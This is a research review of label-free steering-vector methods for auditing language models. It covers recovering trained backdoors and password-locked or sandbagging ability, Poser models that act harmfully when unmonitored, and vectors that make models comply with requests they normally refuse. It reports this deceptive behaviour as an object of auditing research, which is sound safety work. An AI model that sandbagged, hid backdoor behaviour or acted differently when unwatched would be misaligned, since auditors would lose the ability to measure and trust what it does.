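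Both behaviours appeared in both models. Most of the other vectors produced noisy arithmetic, and a few mixed the arithmetic with geometry, botany or a detective story. One vector made the base model write that it loved an unnamed product, which resembles the cheese behaviour but does not reveal it.

Unlike an auditor, the researchers knew what the backdoor did, so as they tuned the settings by hand, they could recognise when the settings started to work.

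The search failed on a subtler backdoor. If a was 4 + 2, the model multiplied the numbers, wrote a = 8 instead of 6, and then continued as usual. Mack and Turner tried various settings, with both vectors and adapters, and never found this behaviour in either version of the model.

This failure probably matters more than the two successes, because Mack and Turner consider the arithmetic backdoor closer to the ones that worry them most, such as a model that inserts vulnerabilities into the code it writes. The failure also makes sense given that the search looks for the largest downstream difference. It is less likely to find a swapped operation, which changes a few digits of the answer, than a switch from arithmetic to a declaration of hatred, which changes almost everything about it.

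Even a successful vector might be hard to recognise. On a problem with a = 5 + 6, it would make the model write a = 30, which looks like an ordinary mistake by a small steered model.

### Minecraft and other contexts

Qwen-14B-Chat was the largest model in the original post, and its steered text was the most fluent. Mack and Turner trained 32 orthogonal vectors on a single prompt that the model normally refuses. One made the model answer as if the question were about the video game Minecraft, and another as if it were about a tabletop role-playing game.

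These vectors also worked on other prompts. With the Minecraft vector, the model explained how to tame a cat, tame a wolf and mine for diamonds in the game, although none of the questions mentioned Minecraft. Its answers contained errors that the unsteered model didn't make, such as recommending raw fish to tame a wolf. The unsteered model correctly suggested bones when the question named Minecraft. An auditor therefore can't judge what a model knows by how accurate its answers are under steering.

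Mack and Turner call the other one a Dungeons and Dragons vector, but this label is probably too narrow. When they asked how to become invisible, the steered model's answer included methods from three other role-playing games. Steering also changed the model's response about an unspecified box from a request for more context to a claim that the box contained a diamond worth 10 gold pieces.

Some vectors made this model and others comply with requests that their safety training had taught them to refuse. Subtracting ten times one such vector made the model refuse to explain how to bake a pie or tie shoes.

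The evidence that these behaviours are consistent comes from a handful of questions and conversations that the researchers chose. They later found that they had used a non-standard chat format. In a preliminary rerun with the correct format, a Minecraft vector appeared again among the first four vectors, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the mistake.

Mack later found a similar effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a deep causal transcoder. One vector made the model reinterpret a question's key words as music theory terms and invent convincing explanations for doing so. Mack describes this example as cherry-picked.

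### The replication on Llama

*ARENA4.0 Capstone* used the same prompt as the Qwen-14B-Chat search, on a much smaller model. Its most surprising find was a pair of vectors that made the model act something like a crisis helpline. The model offered to listen without judgement when the user asked for a joke, and gave the details of a crisis line when the user asked for the nearest airport. *ARENA4.0 Capstone* suggests that developers trained this behaviour into the model deliberately, since the model cites real organisations and phone numbers. If so, the search uncovered a trained behaviour that nobody had been looking for, which is what MELBO is meant to do.

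Other results were weaker. The vectors that changed the language could also damage the answer. When asked how many legs a dog has, the model steered with the German vector replied in broken German mixed with English. The researchers never found a Minecraft vector and didn't attempt the backdoor experiments. They also found the steered answers shallow, which they blamed on the size of the model. The project was short and they were new to the field, so their failure to find a particular vector is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

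### A password-locked mathematics model

Mack's hardest test used a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B that other researchers had trained to hide its ability. Without a password, it imitates the answers of a much weaker model and scores 3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 65% when given the password.

He trained a transcoder with 512 vectors on eight questions, without using the password, and picked the vector that scored best on 32 validation questions. The model steered with this vector scored 23% on 100 test questions, so it recovered (23 − 3)/(65 − 3), or 32%, of the hidden performance. The margin of error on the 23% score is about 8 percentage points either way.

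Choosing the best of 512 vectors didn't inflate this score, because the test questions were separate from the validation questions. The score might even have been higher with more validation questions, since 32 are too few to rank so many vectors reliably and a better one may have been missed. Choosing a vector this way does require questions with known answers.

The result is still impressive for one fixed vector, because solving these problems takes many correct steps in a row. In a comment on a later post, Mack agreed that eliciting complex behaviours that span many tokens is an important goal for MELBO. He added that with at least ten prompts, the newer algorithm tends to find many vectors for the concept most prominent in those prompts. This helps if the hidden behaviour is the prominent concept, but otherwise vectors for something else could crowd it out.

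### Does random noise work as well?

*Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* compares MELBO with random vectors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It adds both kinds at layer 7 of 28, varies their length, and samples answers with some randomness. Three of its experiments test whether steering can make the model reveal or do something it otherwise wouldn't:

- The model answers a multiple-choice maths question by following a hint, a square next to the correct answer in earlier examples. It then has to explain its choice, and usually leaves out the square. Random vectors made it mention the square more often, and MELBO vectors did so more efficiently. Without squares in the examples, the model never mentioned them.
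- A user who claims to be four years old asks how Santa creates gifts. Both kinds of vector made the model more likely to use the word "fiction", which the experiment takes as a sign of a truthful answer.
- The prompt tells the model to answer a maths problem like a toddler who always makes mistakes. Both kinds of vector greatly increased the number of correct answers when the model had to answer directly. They helped only moderately when it could reason first, partly because its habit of reasoning step by step already overrode the instruction.

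These results count against Mack and Turner's impression that random vectors have no useful length. The experimenter added in a discussion of the results that effective MELBO vectors were much shorter than random ones, but sometimes made the model's text more erratic than random vectors eight times as long did.

Noise did much worse on a password-locked maths model. On 32 MATH problems, it didn't improve results when the model always chose its most likely next token, and improved them only slightly with random sampling, even for the best of 100 vectors. Training the model on the best answers it gave under noise didn't help either. Mack's 23% looks much better, but the two experiments used different numbers of vectors and different ways of choosing among them, and the noise experiment didn't include MELBO on this model. A direct comparison would use the same number of vectors and the same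 validation questions for both methods.

The post calls its overall results lukewarm, because vectors of either kind rarely recovered a hidden behaviour completely.

### Vectors optimised on one example

If an auditor already knows which behaviour to look for, a single example may be enough to train a steering vector. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* trains a vector to raise or lower the probability of a chosen response to one prompt.

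The clearest test uses Poser, a collection of models that choose between a harmful and a benign action in fictional scenarios. Some of them choose the harmful action only when the scenario implies that nobody is monitoring them. The experiment took one such model and trained each vector on a single prompt on which it behaved well. The best vector gave these results:

| Intervention | Prompts on which the model's choice changed |
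|---|---|
| Adding the vector where the model normally behaves well | 93.4% |
| Subtracting it where the model normally behaves badly | 83.4% |
| Subtracting it where the model normally behaves well | 1.1% |
| Adding it where the model normally behaves badly | 15.9% |

A good vector should score high in the first two rows and low in the others. Poser had tried CAA using only prompts on which the model behaved well, and found that both adding and subtracting the resulting vector led to harmful choices. A vector found from one example with a specified response therefore did better here than one found by contrasting many examples that didn't include the bad behaviour.

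The table gives results for the vector that did best on the test set, so they are somewhat optimistic. Results varied a lot with the training prompt, although among the longer vectors, the median one also did well.

The same post describes MELBO as a complement to targeted searches, since it can find unexpected behaviours but may not find a particular one. On Qwen-14B-Chat, for example, only two of the 32 vectors had the general effect on refusals that a targeted search would have aimed for.

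### Models that underperform on purpose

Most tests from 2025 and 2026 that resemble a real audit concern sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) trained or prompted three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to sandbag. They used a supervised method, recording the residual stream on 40 questions while a model answered honestly and again while it sandbagged, and taking the direction between the two averages. They then set the stream's position along this direction to its honest value at one layer.

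This recovered at least 70% of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice science questions in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. On a second set of questions, with the same directions and layers, it did so in 25 runs, and the median fell to 82%.

Mack's label-free vector recovered only 32%, but its task was much harder, because a MATH problem can need a long chain of correct reasoning while a multiple-choice question needs one correct letter. Tan and colleagues also had recordings of the model answering honestly, which an auditor can't make without knowing what makes the model stop sandbagging.

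The method failed at every layer on 15 other models, whose training had changed the whole residual stream whenever the password was missing. Reinserting the attention keys and values that a password had produced restored these models' full performance. Even a wrong password in the same format worked as well as the right one. For this kind of lock, changing one direction at one layer may never be enough, however good the search for that direction.

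Mack, Panickssery and Turner returned to password-locked models in 2026 with a new method. Tan and colleagues describe it as using a tensor decomposition to select rank-one adapters on the attention outputs of several layers. The method recovers hidden ability in these models, but Mack, Panickssery and Turner didn't evaluate it on models like the 15 on which the single-layer edit failed.

A gain in performance also doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team tried to identify which models were hiding their abilities. Fine-tuning was the most effective way to detect them, but some benign models improved about as much as the sandbagging ones. Steering has the same problem, since the arithmetic vector greatly improved the accuracy of Qwen-1.8B, which nobody had trained to hide anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* suggests that focusing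 on bringing out a model's full ability may be more practical than working out why it was missing.

Another way to search without specifying the behaviour is to compare two models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the activations of a suspect model with those of a clean reference model on ordinary, unlabelled text. This method looks for what training has changed rather than for the vectors that most change later activations, so it might suit subtle backdoors better. But an auditor may not have a clean reference model, and MELBO needs only the suspect model.

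### The work of reading the results

Mack reported that with the newer algorithm, generating text with the steered models had become the bottleneck, rather than training the vectors. Reading the text takes even longer. Testing 512 vectors on ten prompts each produces 5,120 answers, which would take a person about 28 hours to read at 20 seconds each.

Reading the output of only a sample of vectors saves time but can easily miss a rare behaviour. If each vector has a 1% chance of showing a backdoor, someone who reads the output of 32 vectors has just over a one-in-four chance of seeing it. They would have to read the output of about 300 to have a 95% chance.

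A language model could read much of the steered output. Mack suggested training thousands of vectors, possibly at several lengths, and having a trusted model flag strange behaviour. In the original post, he and Turner also proposed having a trusted model write questions to test how consistent each vector's effect is. They wanted measures of diversity and fluency so that people could concentrate on vectors that score well on both. Without such measures, it is hard to compare settings or tell how often a vector that works on one prompt damages the model's writing on others.

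Fluency is hard to measure. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* scores steered text by how improbable it is under a base model given examples of normal answers. In a test with Gemma-2-2B, consistently false answers scored as more abnormal than answers that switched abruptly from false to true. The score therefore reflects how unexpected the text is as well as how coherent it is.

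A filter that throws out the most surprising text could discard the hidden behaviours an auditor is looking for. Using the score to flag answers for a closer look would be safer, but it might still miss the backdoor that multiplies instead of adding, because that backdoor's answers look like ordinary working with a mistake.

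## Do these vectors correspond to features the model uses?

A steering vector can change a model's behaviour consistently even if the unsteered model never uses that direction. For a model to use a direction, earlier layers have to write to it on some input, and later layers have to respond to it. Label-free search tests only whether later layers respond. Mack and Turner argued in 2024 that a large response is enough to identify real features, and Mack later added a more specific argument.

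### The argument from large effects

According to the first argument, a vector probably represents something the model uses if it changes later activations much more than a random vector of the same length does. Most vectors of that length have little effect, and training is unlikely to make later layers respond strongly to a meaningless direction.

The first step is sound, since only the blocks in between can give one direction a larger effect than another at the same length. The second step is weaker, because the training loss doesn't penalize a response that never occurs. Suppose a block computes x + 5y from two entries of its input, and y is zero on every training text. The weight 5 never affects the output, so its gradient is always zero and it keeps its initial value. A search would choose y, which has five times the effect of x, although the model has never used it. Weight decay, which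 shrinks all weights a little at each training step, would slowly remove such weights.

The search found two backdoor behaviours that Mack and Turner had trained into the model, which shows that the argument sometimes works. But it doesn't show what share of the vectors correspond to anything the model learned.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) challenge the argument most directly in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. They tested four behaviours at three layers in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, giving 36 combinations. They measured each behaviour by the probability of one telling first word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They computed the second derivatives of the resulting loss with respect to the steering vector and called the 15 directions with the strongest curvature "sharp". Then they steered with only the part of the CAA vector that lay along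 these directions.

In every combination, this part steered the wrong way on 53% to 100% of the test inputs. It made up only 1 to 5% of the CAA vector's squared length, but removing it improved the generated text in all 25 conditions tested.

Azizi and colleagues argue that the directions their matrix picks out have effects that vary erratically from input to input, so a large effect doesn't indicate a meaningful concept. This matters for MELBO because the main term in their matrix is an average of JᵀFJ, the same kind of matrix that gives the KL divergence for short vectors. A KL-based search at a small radius would therefore favour similar directions.

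Their results only partly support this. A rate of 53% is close to chance, so it does look erratic. But on refusal in Llama-3.1-8B the rate was 100% at all three layers, so the vector had the same kind of effect on every input, just with the wrong sign. The CAA vector also had the wrong sign at most layers on three of the four tasks. In addition, the experiment measures control over one chosen behaviour, while a MELBO vector only has to bring out some coherent behaviour.

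Their way of averaging, like the original MELBO objective, gives a high score to directions whose effects differ between prompts. Many of these effects would cancel out in a deep causal transcoder. The Jacobian vectors of Ayyub and Strand, which also have the largest effects at short lengths, steered Qwen3-14B more strongly than CAA did. So a large effect for a given length isn't a bad sign in general, but it doesn't prove that a vector corresponds to a feature the model uses.

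### The argument from persistent circuits

Mack's second argument relies on the hypothesis that motivates the deep causal transcoder, which is that many behaviours depend on simple two-step circuits. If the effects of these circuits persist over many layers while the effects of unimportant features fade, the map from source layer to target layer is roughly a sum of simple gates. A transcoder that fits this map well should then have input directions that the model uses.

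This argument could explain why a vector often brings out a single theme. The first argument doesn't, because a vector halfway between two features might also have a large effect. But if the map is a sum of nonlinear gates whose directions don't overlap too much, a good fit should return the features rather than mixtures of them, as in the earlier example with quadratic gates.

The weak point is the assumption that the map is a sum of one-step gates, which can't represent computations that need many steps in sequence. Mack assigns these computations to an error term and hopes that it is small. One could test the assumption by adding two of the vectors together and checking whether the transcoder predicts the combined effect. If it predicts the effects of single vectors well but pairs badly, its gates are probably not the ones the model uses.

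### Activations the model never visits

A reader of the original post objected that the vectors can push activations outside the region they occupy on real text. Steering would then show what someone can make the network do, which may differ from how the network works. The reader compared this to altering a computer program's memory, which can make the program run code it would otherwise never run. That code doesn't explain the program's normal output.

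Optimisation can make a network produce almost any output. In the same discussion, someone pointed out that even a network with random weights can output a given fact if one optimises its input embeddings for that purpose. MELBO is less exposed to this problem because it optimises only the size of the change in later activations, not the likelihood of a particular text. A fluent answer about Minecraft is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the search, and the later layers must already be able to produce such an answer. It is uncertain whether any real input would make them do so.

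Auditors are often searching for behaviour outside the normal region, since a backdoor's trigger may also cause unusual activations. The reader who raised the objection agreed that a search confined to normal activations wouldn't work for backdoors.

This reply is good but covers only some of the unusual activations. Some would occur if a user typed the right trigger, while others can't result from any text. If users can only send text, an auditor needs to worry about the first kind, but the search doesn't separate the two. Another reader suggested looking for a plausible prompt that produces activations similar to those under the vector. The first reader doubted this would be a strong test, because a search over token sequences is flexible enough to succeed for many vectors. Running the same test on random vectors would show how easily it succeeds.

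### More than 800 vectors that write code

If each vector corresponded to its own feature, a vector at right angles to it should usually do something else. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* describes a striking exception. Goldman-Wetzler began with a MELBO vector of length 7, added at layer 8, that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python. The next step was to train vectors that reproduced this one's effect, as follows:

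1. Steer the model with the first vector and record its layer-16 activations, averaged over the tokens.
2. Train a new vector by gradient descent to bring the average layer-16 activations as close as possible to that record.
3. After each step, subtract the parts of the new vector that lie along any earlier vector.
4. Keep the result and start again.

The procedure generated 1,558 vectors before the new ones started to shrink to zero. More than 800 of them made the model write code, mostly in Python but sometimes in another language, such as JavaScript. Vector 893 produced code, while vector 894 produced a mixture of code and the model's usual answer. After about vector 1,032, most no longer produced code, and after about 1,300, most answers were what the model would have written without steering. The code vectors also worked on other types of prompts.

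The new vectors were much longer than the first. Nothing limited their length. It rose to about 20, stayed high until around vector 700, and then gradually fell to zero. When Goldman-Wetzler shortened some of them to length 7, the model gave its usual answer.

### Plain and rescaled averages

Turner asked whether the vectors could be combined, and at first it seemed they couldn't. A reader then pointed out that the average of orthogonal vectors is shorter than the vectors themselves. The average of n orthogonal vectors of length 20 has length 20/√n, and each vector contributes only 20/n to it.

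| Vectors averaged | Length of the average | Length each vector contributes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | Code |
| 2 | 14.1 | 10 | Code in some runs |
| 3 | 11.5 | 6.7 | No code |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1 | Usual answer |

Single vectors already fail at length 7, so it isn't surprising that the average of twenty, which is even shorter, also failed. Multiplying an average of n vectors by √n restores its length to 20, and these rescaled averages did make the model write code. Each vector in a rescaled average of twenty contributes a length of only 4.5, which would be too short by itself, so the small contributions must add up somewhere in the later layers.

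Rescaling worked less well for other behaviours. Goldman-Wetzler also made orthogonal copies of a vector for science problems, but rescaled averages of those copies produced science problems only some of the time.

### Could there be one true direction?

Perhaps the model has a single direction for code, d, and each vector contains a little of it along with a lot of harmless noise. Geometry limits how much of d they can contain. If d has length 1, the squared cosines between d and any set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, by Pythagoras' theorem. So n orthogonal vectors can all have the same cosine c with d only if

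n c² ≤ 1, or c ≤ 1/√n.

At most 11 orthogonal vectors can each have a cosine of 0.3 with d. For 800 orthogonal vectors, the shared cosine can be at most about 0.035, whereas a random vector in 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.022. The code vectors would therefore be at most about 1.6 times as closely aligned with d as random vectors.

At length 20, a vector with a cosine of 0.035 extends 0.71 along d. The original vector could extend equally far at length 7 with a cosine of 0.10, but then 99% of its squared length would be noise. That would be odd for a vector that a search selected for its effect, because turning it towards d would have strengthened the effect without making it longer.

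If this explanation is right, some random vectors should also make the model write code. At length 20, their component along d has a standard deviation of 0.44, so about one in 18 would reach the 0.71 needed. Trying a hundred random vectors of this length would be an easy way to check this.

The plain averages are the best evidence against the single-direction explanation. If every vector has a component of 0.71 along d, their average does too, and most of the noise cancels. The average of twenty vectors should then work at least as well as a single vector, but it had no effect. The reader who proposed the explanation agreed that this result contradicts it.

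### Many directions with one effect

Another reader was not surprised by the experiment, because layers 9 to 16 compute a nonlinear function, which can turn orthogonal inputs into nearly identical outputs. The reader confirmed that different code vectors produced very similar layer-16 activations, while random vectors did not. The similarity is partly a result of the training, which deliberately matched those activations.

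A linear map can also send orthogonal inputs to the same output. For example, the function x + y gives 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). But it responds most strongly to the direction (1, 1), and both inputs work because they have a component along that one true direction. This explanation therefore differs from one based on a single true direction only if the later layers respond nonlinearly.

A simple nonlinear rule fits all the results for code. Under this rule, the model writes code when the part of the added vector that lies in the space spanned by the 800 vectors has a squared length above about 200. The squared length is 400 for a single vector of length 20 or any average rescaled to that length, and 49 for a vector of length 7. Without rescaling, the averages of two, three and twenty vectors have squared lengths of 200, 133 and 20, so the average of two is borderline. But the space has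 800 of the 2,048 dimensions and contains about 39% of a random vector's squared length, so under this rule nearly every random vector of length 23 would make the model write code. That seems unlikely, so the true response is probably more selective.

### Many related features

Goldman-Wetzler suggests that the model may represent a common concept redundantly. Code, for example, has to combine with many other concepts, so the model might have several directions for it and use whichever interferes least with the rest. If so, common concepts should have more vectors than rare ones. The KL plots mentioned earlier seemed to support this, but a closer reading of the outputs found around 800 vectors each for science problems and speaking like an alien too. Similar counts for such different behaviours suggest that the number of vectors depends more on the size of the residual stream or the training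 procedure than on the concept.

Another proposal is that each vector represents a different token that often appears in code. The model would plan to write that token soon, and code would follow. This might explain why the plain averages failed, but it less easily explains why the rescaled averages worked.

The vectors could also be artefacts with no natural role in the model, and their great length makes this more plausible. Goldman-Wetzler counts the vectors' success on other prompts as evidence against this, but an artefact could work on many prompts too. A better test would be to have the model write a lot of ordinary code and check whether any of the vectors appear strongly in its activations. It would also help to repeat the training with a penalty on length. If hundreds of orthogonal vectors still worked at length 7, a single true direction would become even less plausible.

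No explanation fits all the results well. It seems most plausible to me that the vectors mix several related features with content that the later layers mostly ignore, but the experiment covers only one small model. In any case, finding hundreds of orthogonal vectors is not evidence of hundreds of distinct features.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Researchers can also ablate a direction, which means removing the part of the activations that lies along it. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Mack found more than 200 directions that reduced refusals when added. Ablating a single one had little effect, but ablating their average had a much larger effect.

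Mack's explanation is that the model ordinarily uses one primary direction, but many secondary directions can trigger the same response. For example, a later block might respond to a + b, while ordinary text changes only a. Increasing either one would then trigger the block. Removing a would disable the response, but removing b would have no effect because there is nothing to remove. Addition therefore tests whether later layers respond to a direction, while ablation tests whether the model relies on it for the inputs at hand.

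The ablation results alone could also be explained by every vector being the same direction plus noise. If each vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the primary direction and is otherwise random, removing one vector leaves 64% of an activation along the primary direction, since 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Removing the average of 200 such vectors leaves less than 1%, because the average has a cosine above 0.99 with the primary direction.

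If the vectors are noisy copies of one feature, their average should be unusually effective when added at the same length. Mack found that it beat a typical vector but not the best one. This counts against the differences being pure noise, although a stronger push isn't always more effective. As a cleaner test, Mack suggests replacing many similar directions in a transcoder with their average and measuring how much worse the transcoder reproduces the map's second derivatives. If the directions are noisy copies of one feature, the fit should barely get worse.

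A vector found without labels may be useful to an auditor even if ablating it has no effect. For example, ablating a backdoor's direction would do nothing on any prompt without the trigger.

### Different vectors for the same behaviour

Vectors made from labelled examples aren't unique either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) explains this with the Jacobian J from the steered layer to the output scores. If Jw = 0 for some vector w, then J(v + w) = Jv, so the steering vectors v and v + w have the same effect on the output scores to first order. We therefore can't tell from the model's behaviour which of the two vectors represents the concept.

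They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits, such as politeness. Adding a random vector of length 1, orthogonal to the steering vector, changed the trait scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. But the original steering vector was still there, and if its length were 5, the addition would turn it by only 11 degrees. The experiment therefore shows that some noise is harmless, but not that an orthogonal vector works by itself, as the code vectors do.

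They also compared vectors from two extraction methods. The cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This could mean that both vectors worked or that neither had much effect.

MELBO fixes the length of its vectors, which makes them less ambiguous. A component with no effect uses up length that could go to components that change later activations, so the search tends to remove it. The 800 code vectors had no such limit, which may be why they could contain large components that had no effect.

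*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tests CAA on 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, and all seven worked about equally well on average. The vectors tended to succeed on the same behaviours but often on different questions. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the questions overall, and on half for some behaviours.

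Steering was more reliable when the differences between the positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. The thesis concludes that the unreliable behaviours don't have a representation that a single direction can approximate well. If that is right, the same limit applies to label-free vectors. A search might find a vector that works well on its training prompt, but no fixed vector would work on every other prompt.

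### Curved activation space

Some concepts seem to lie along curves. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* gives an example from Llama-3.1 8B. When the model answers questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday, its activations for the seven days form a rough circle. Steering along the circle moves the answer smoothly from one day to the next, but steering in a straight line cuts across it, and the model sometimes predicts words that aren't days.

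If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Friday is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, far from every day. A fixed vector also has different effects at different starting points. The step from Monday to Tuesday has a cosine similarity of −0.90 with the step from Thursday to Friday, so a vector that correctly moves Monday forward by a day would push Thursday almost directly away from Friday. A vector can therefore represent something real and still steer many inputs the wrong way.

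*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem with numerical predictions. The model represented a normal distribution with a mean of 300, and the aim was to raise the mean to 500 without changing the spread. Straight-line steering had widened the distribution by the time its mean reached 500, while steering along the curve kept the spread close to its original value.

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) measured curvature by dividing the distance along the data by the straight-line distance. This ratio is 1 on a straight line, and would be about 1.38 between Monday and Friday if the days of the week were evenly spaced around a circle. They found large distortions that varied by concept. Their nonlinear method beat a linear one based on the main directions of variation, particularly where the distortion was strong.

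Following a curve usually requires some knowledge of what it represents. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need labelled centres for each class, and it reliably moves a model to the intended answer on four arithmetic tasks. But it still steers towards a known class, so it doesn't replace a search for unknown behaviours.

A MELBO search starts from the activations on one or a few prompts. If the model represents a feature along a curve, the resulting vector may follow that curve only near those activations. Testing the vector on prompts with very different activations would show how widely its effect holds. If it has the same effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others, the model may still use the feature, but a single fixed vector doesn't describe it correctly.
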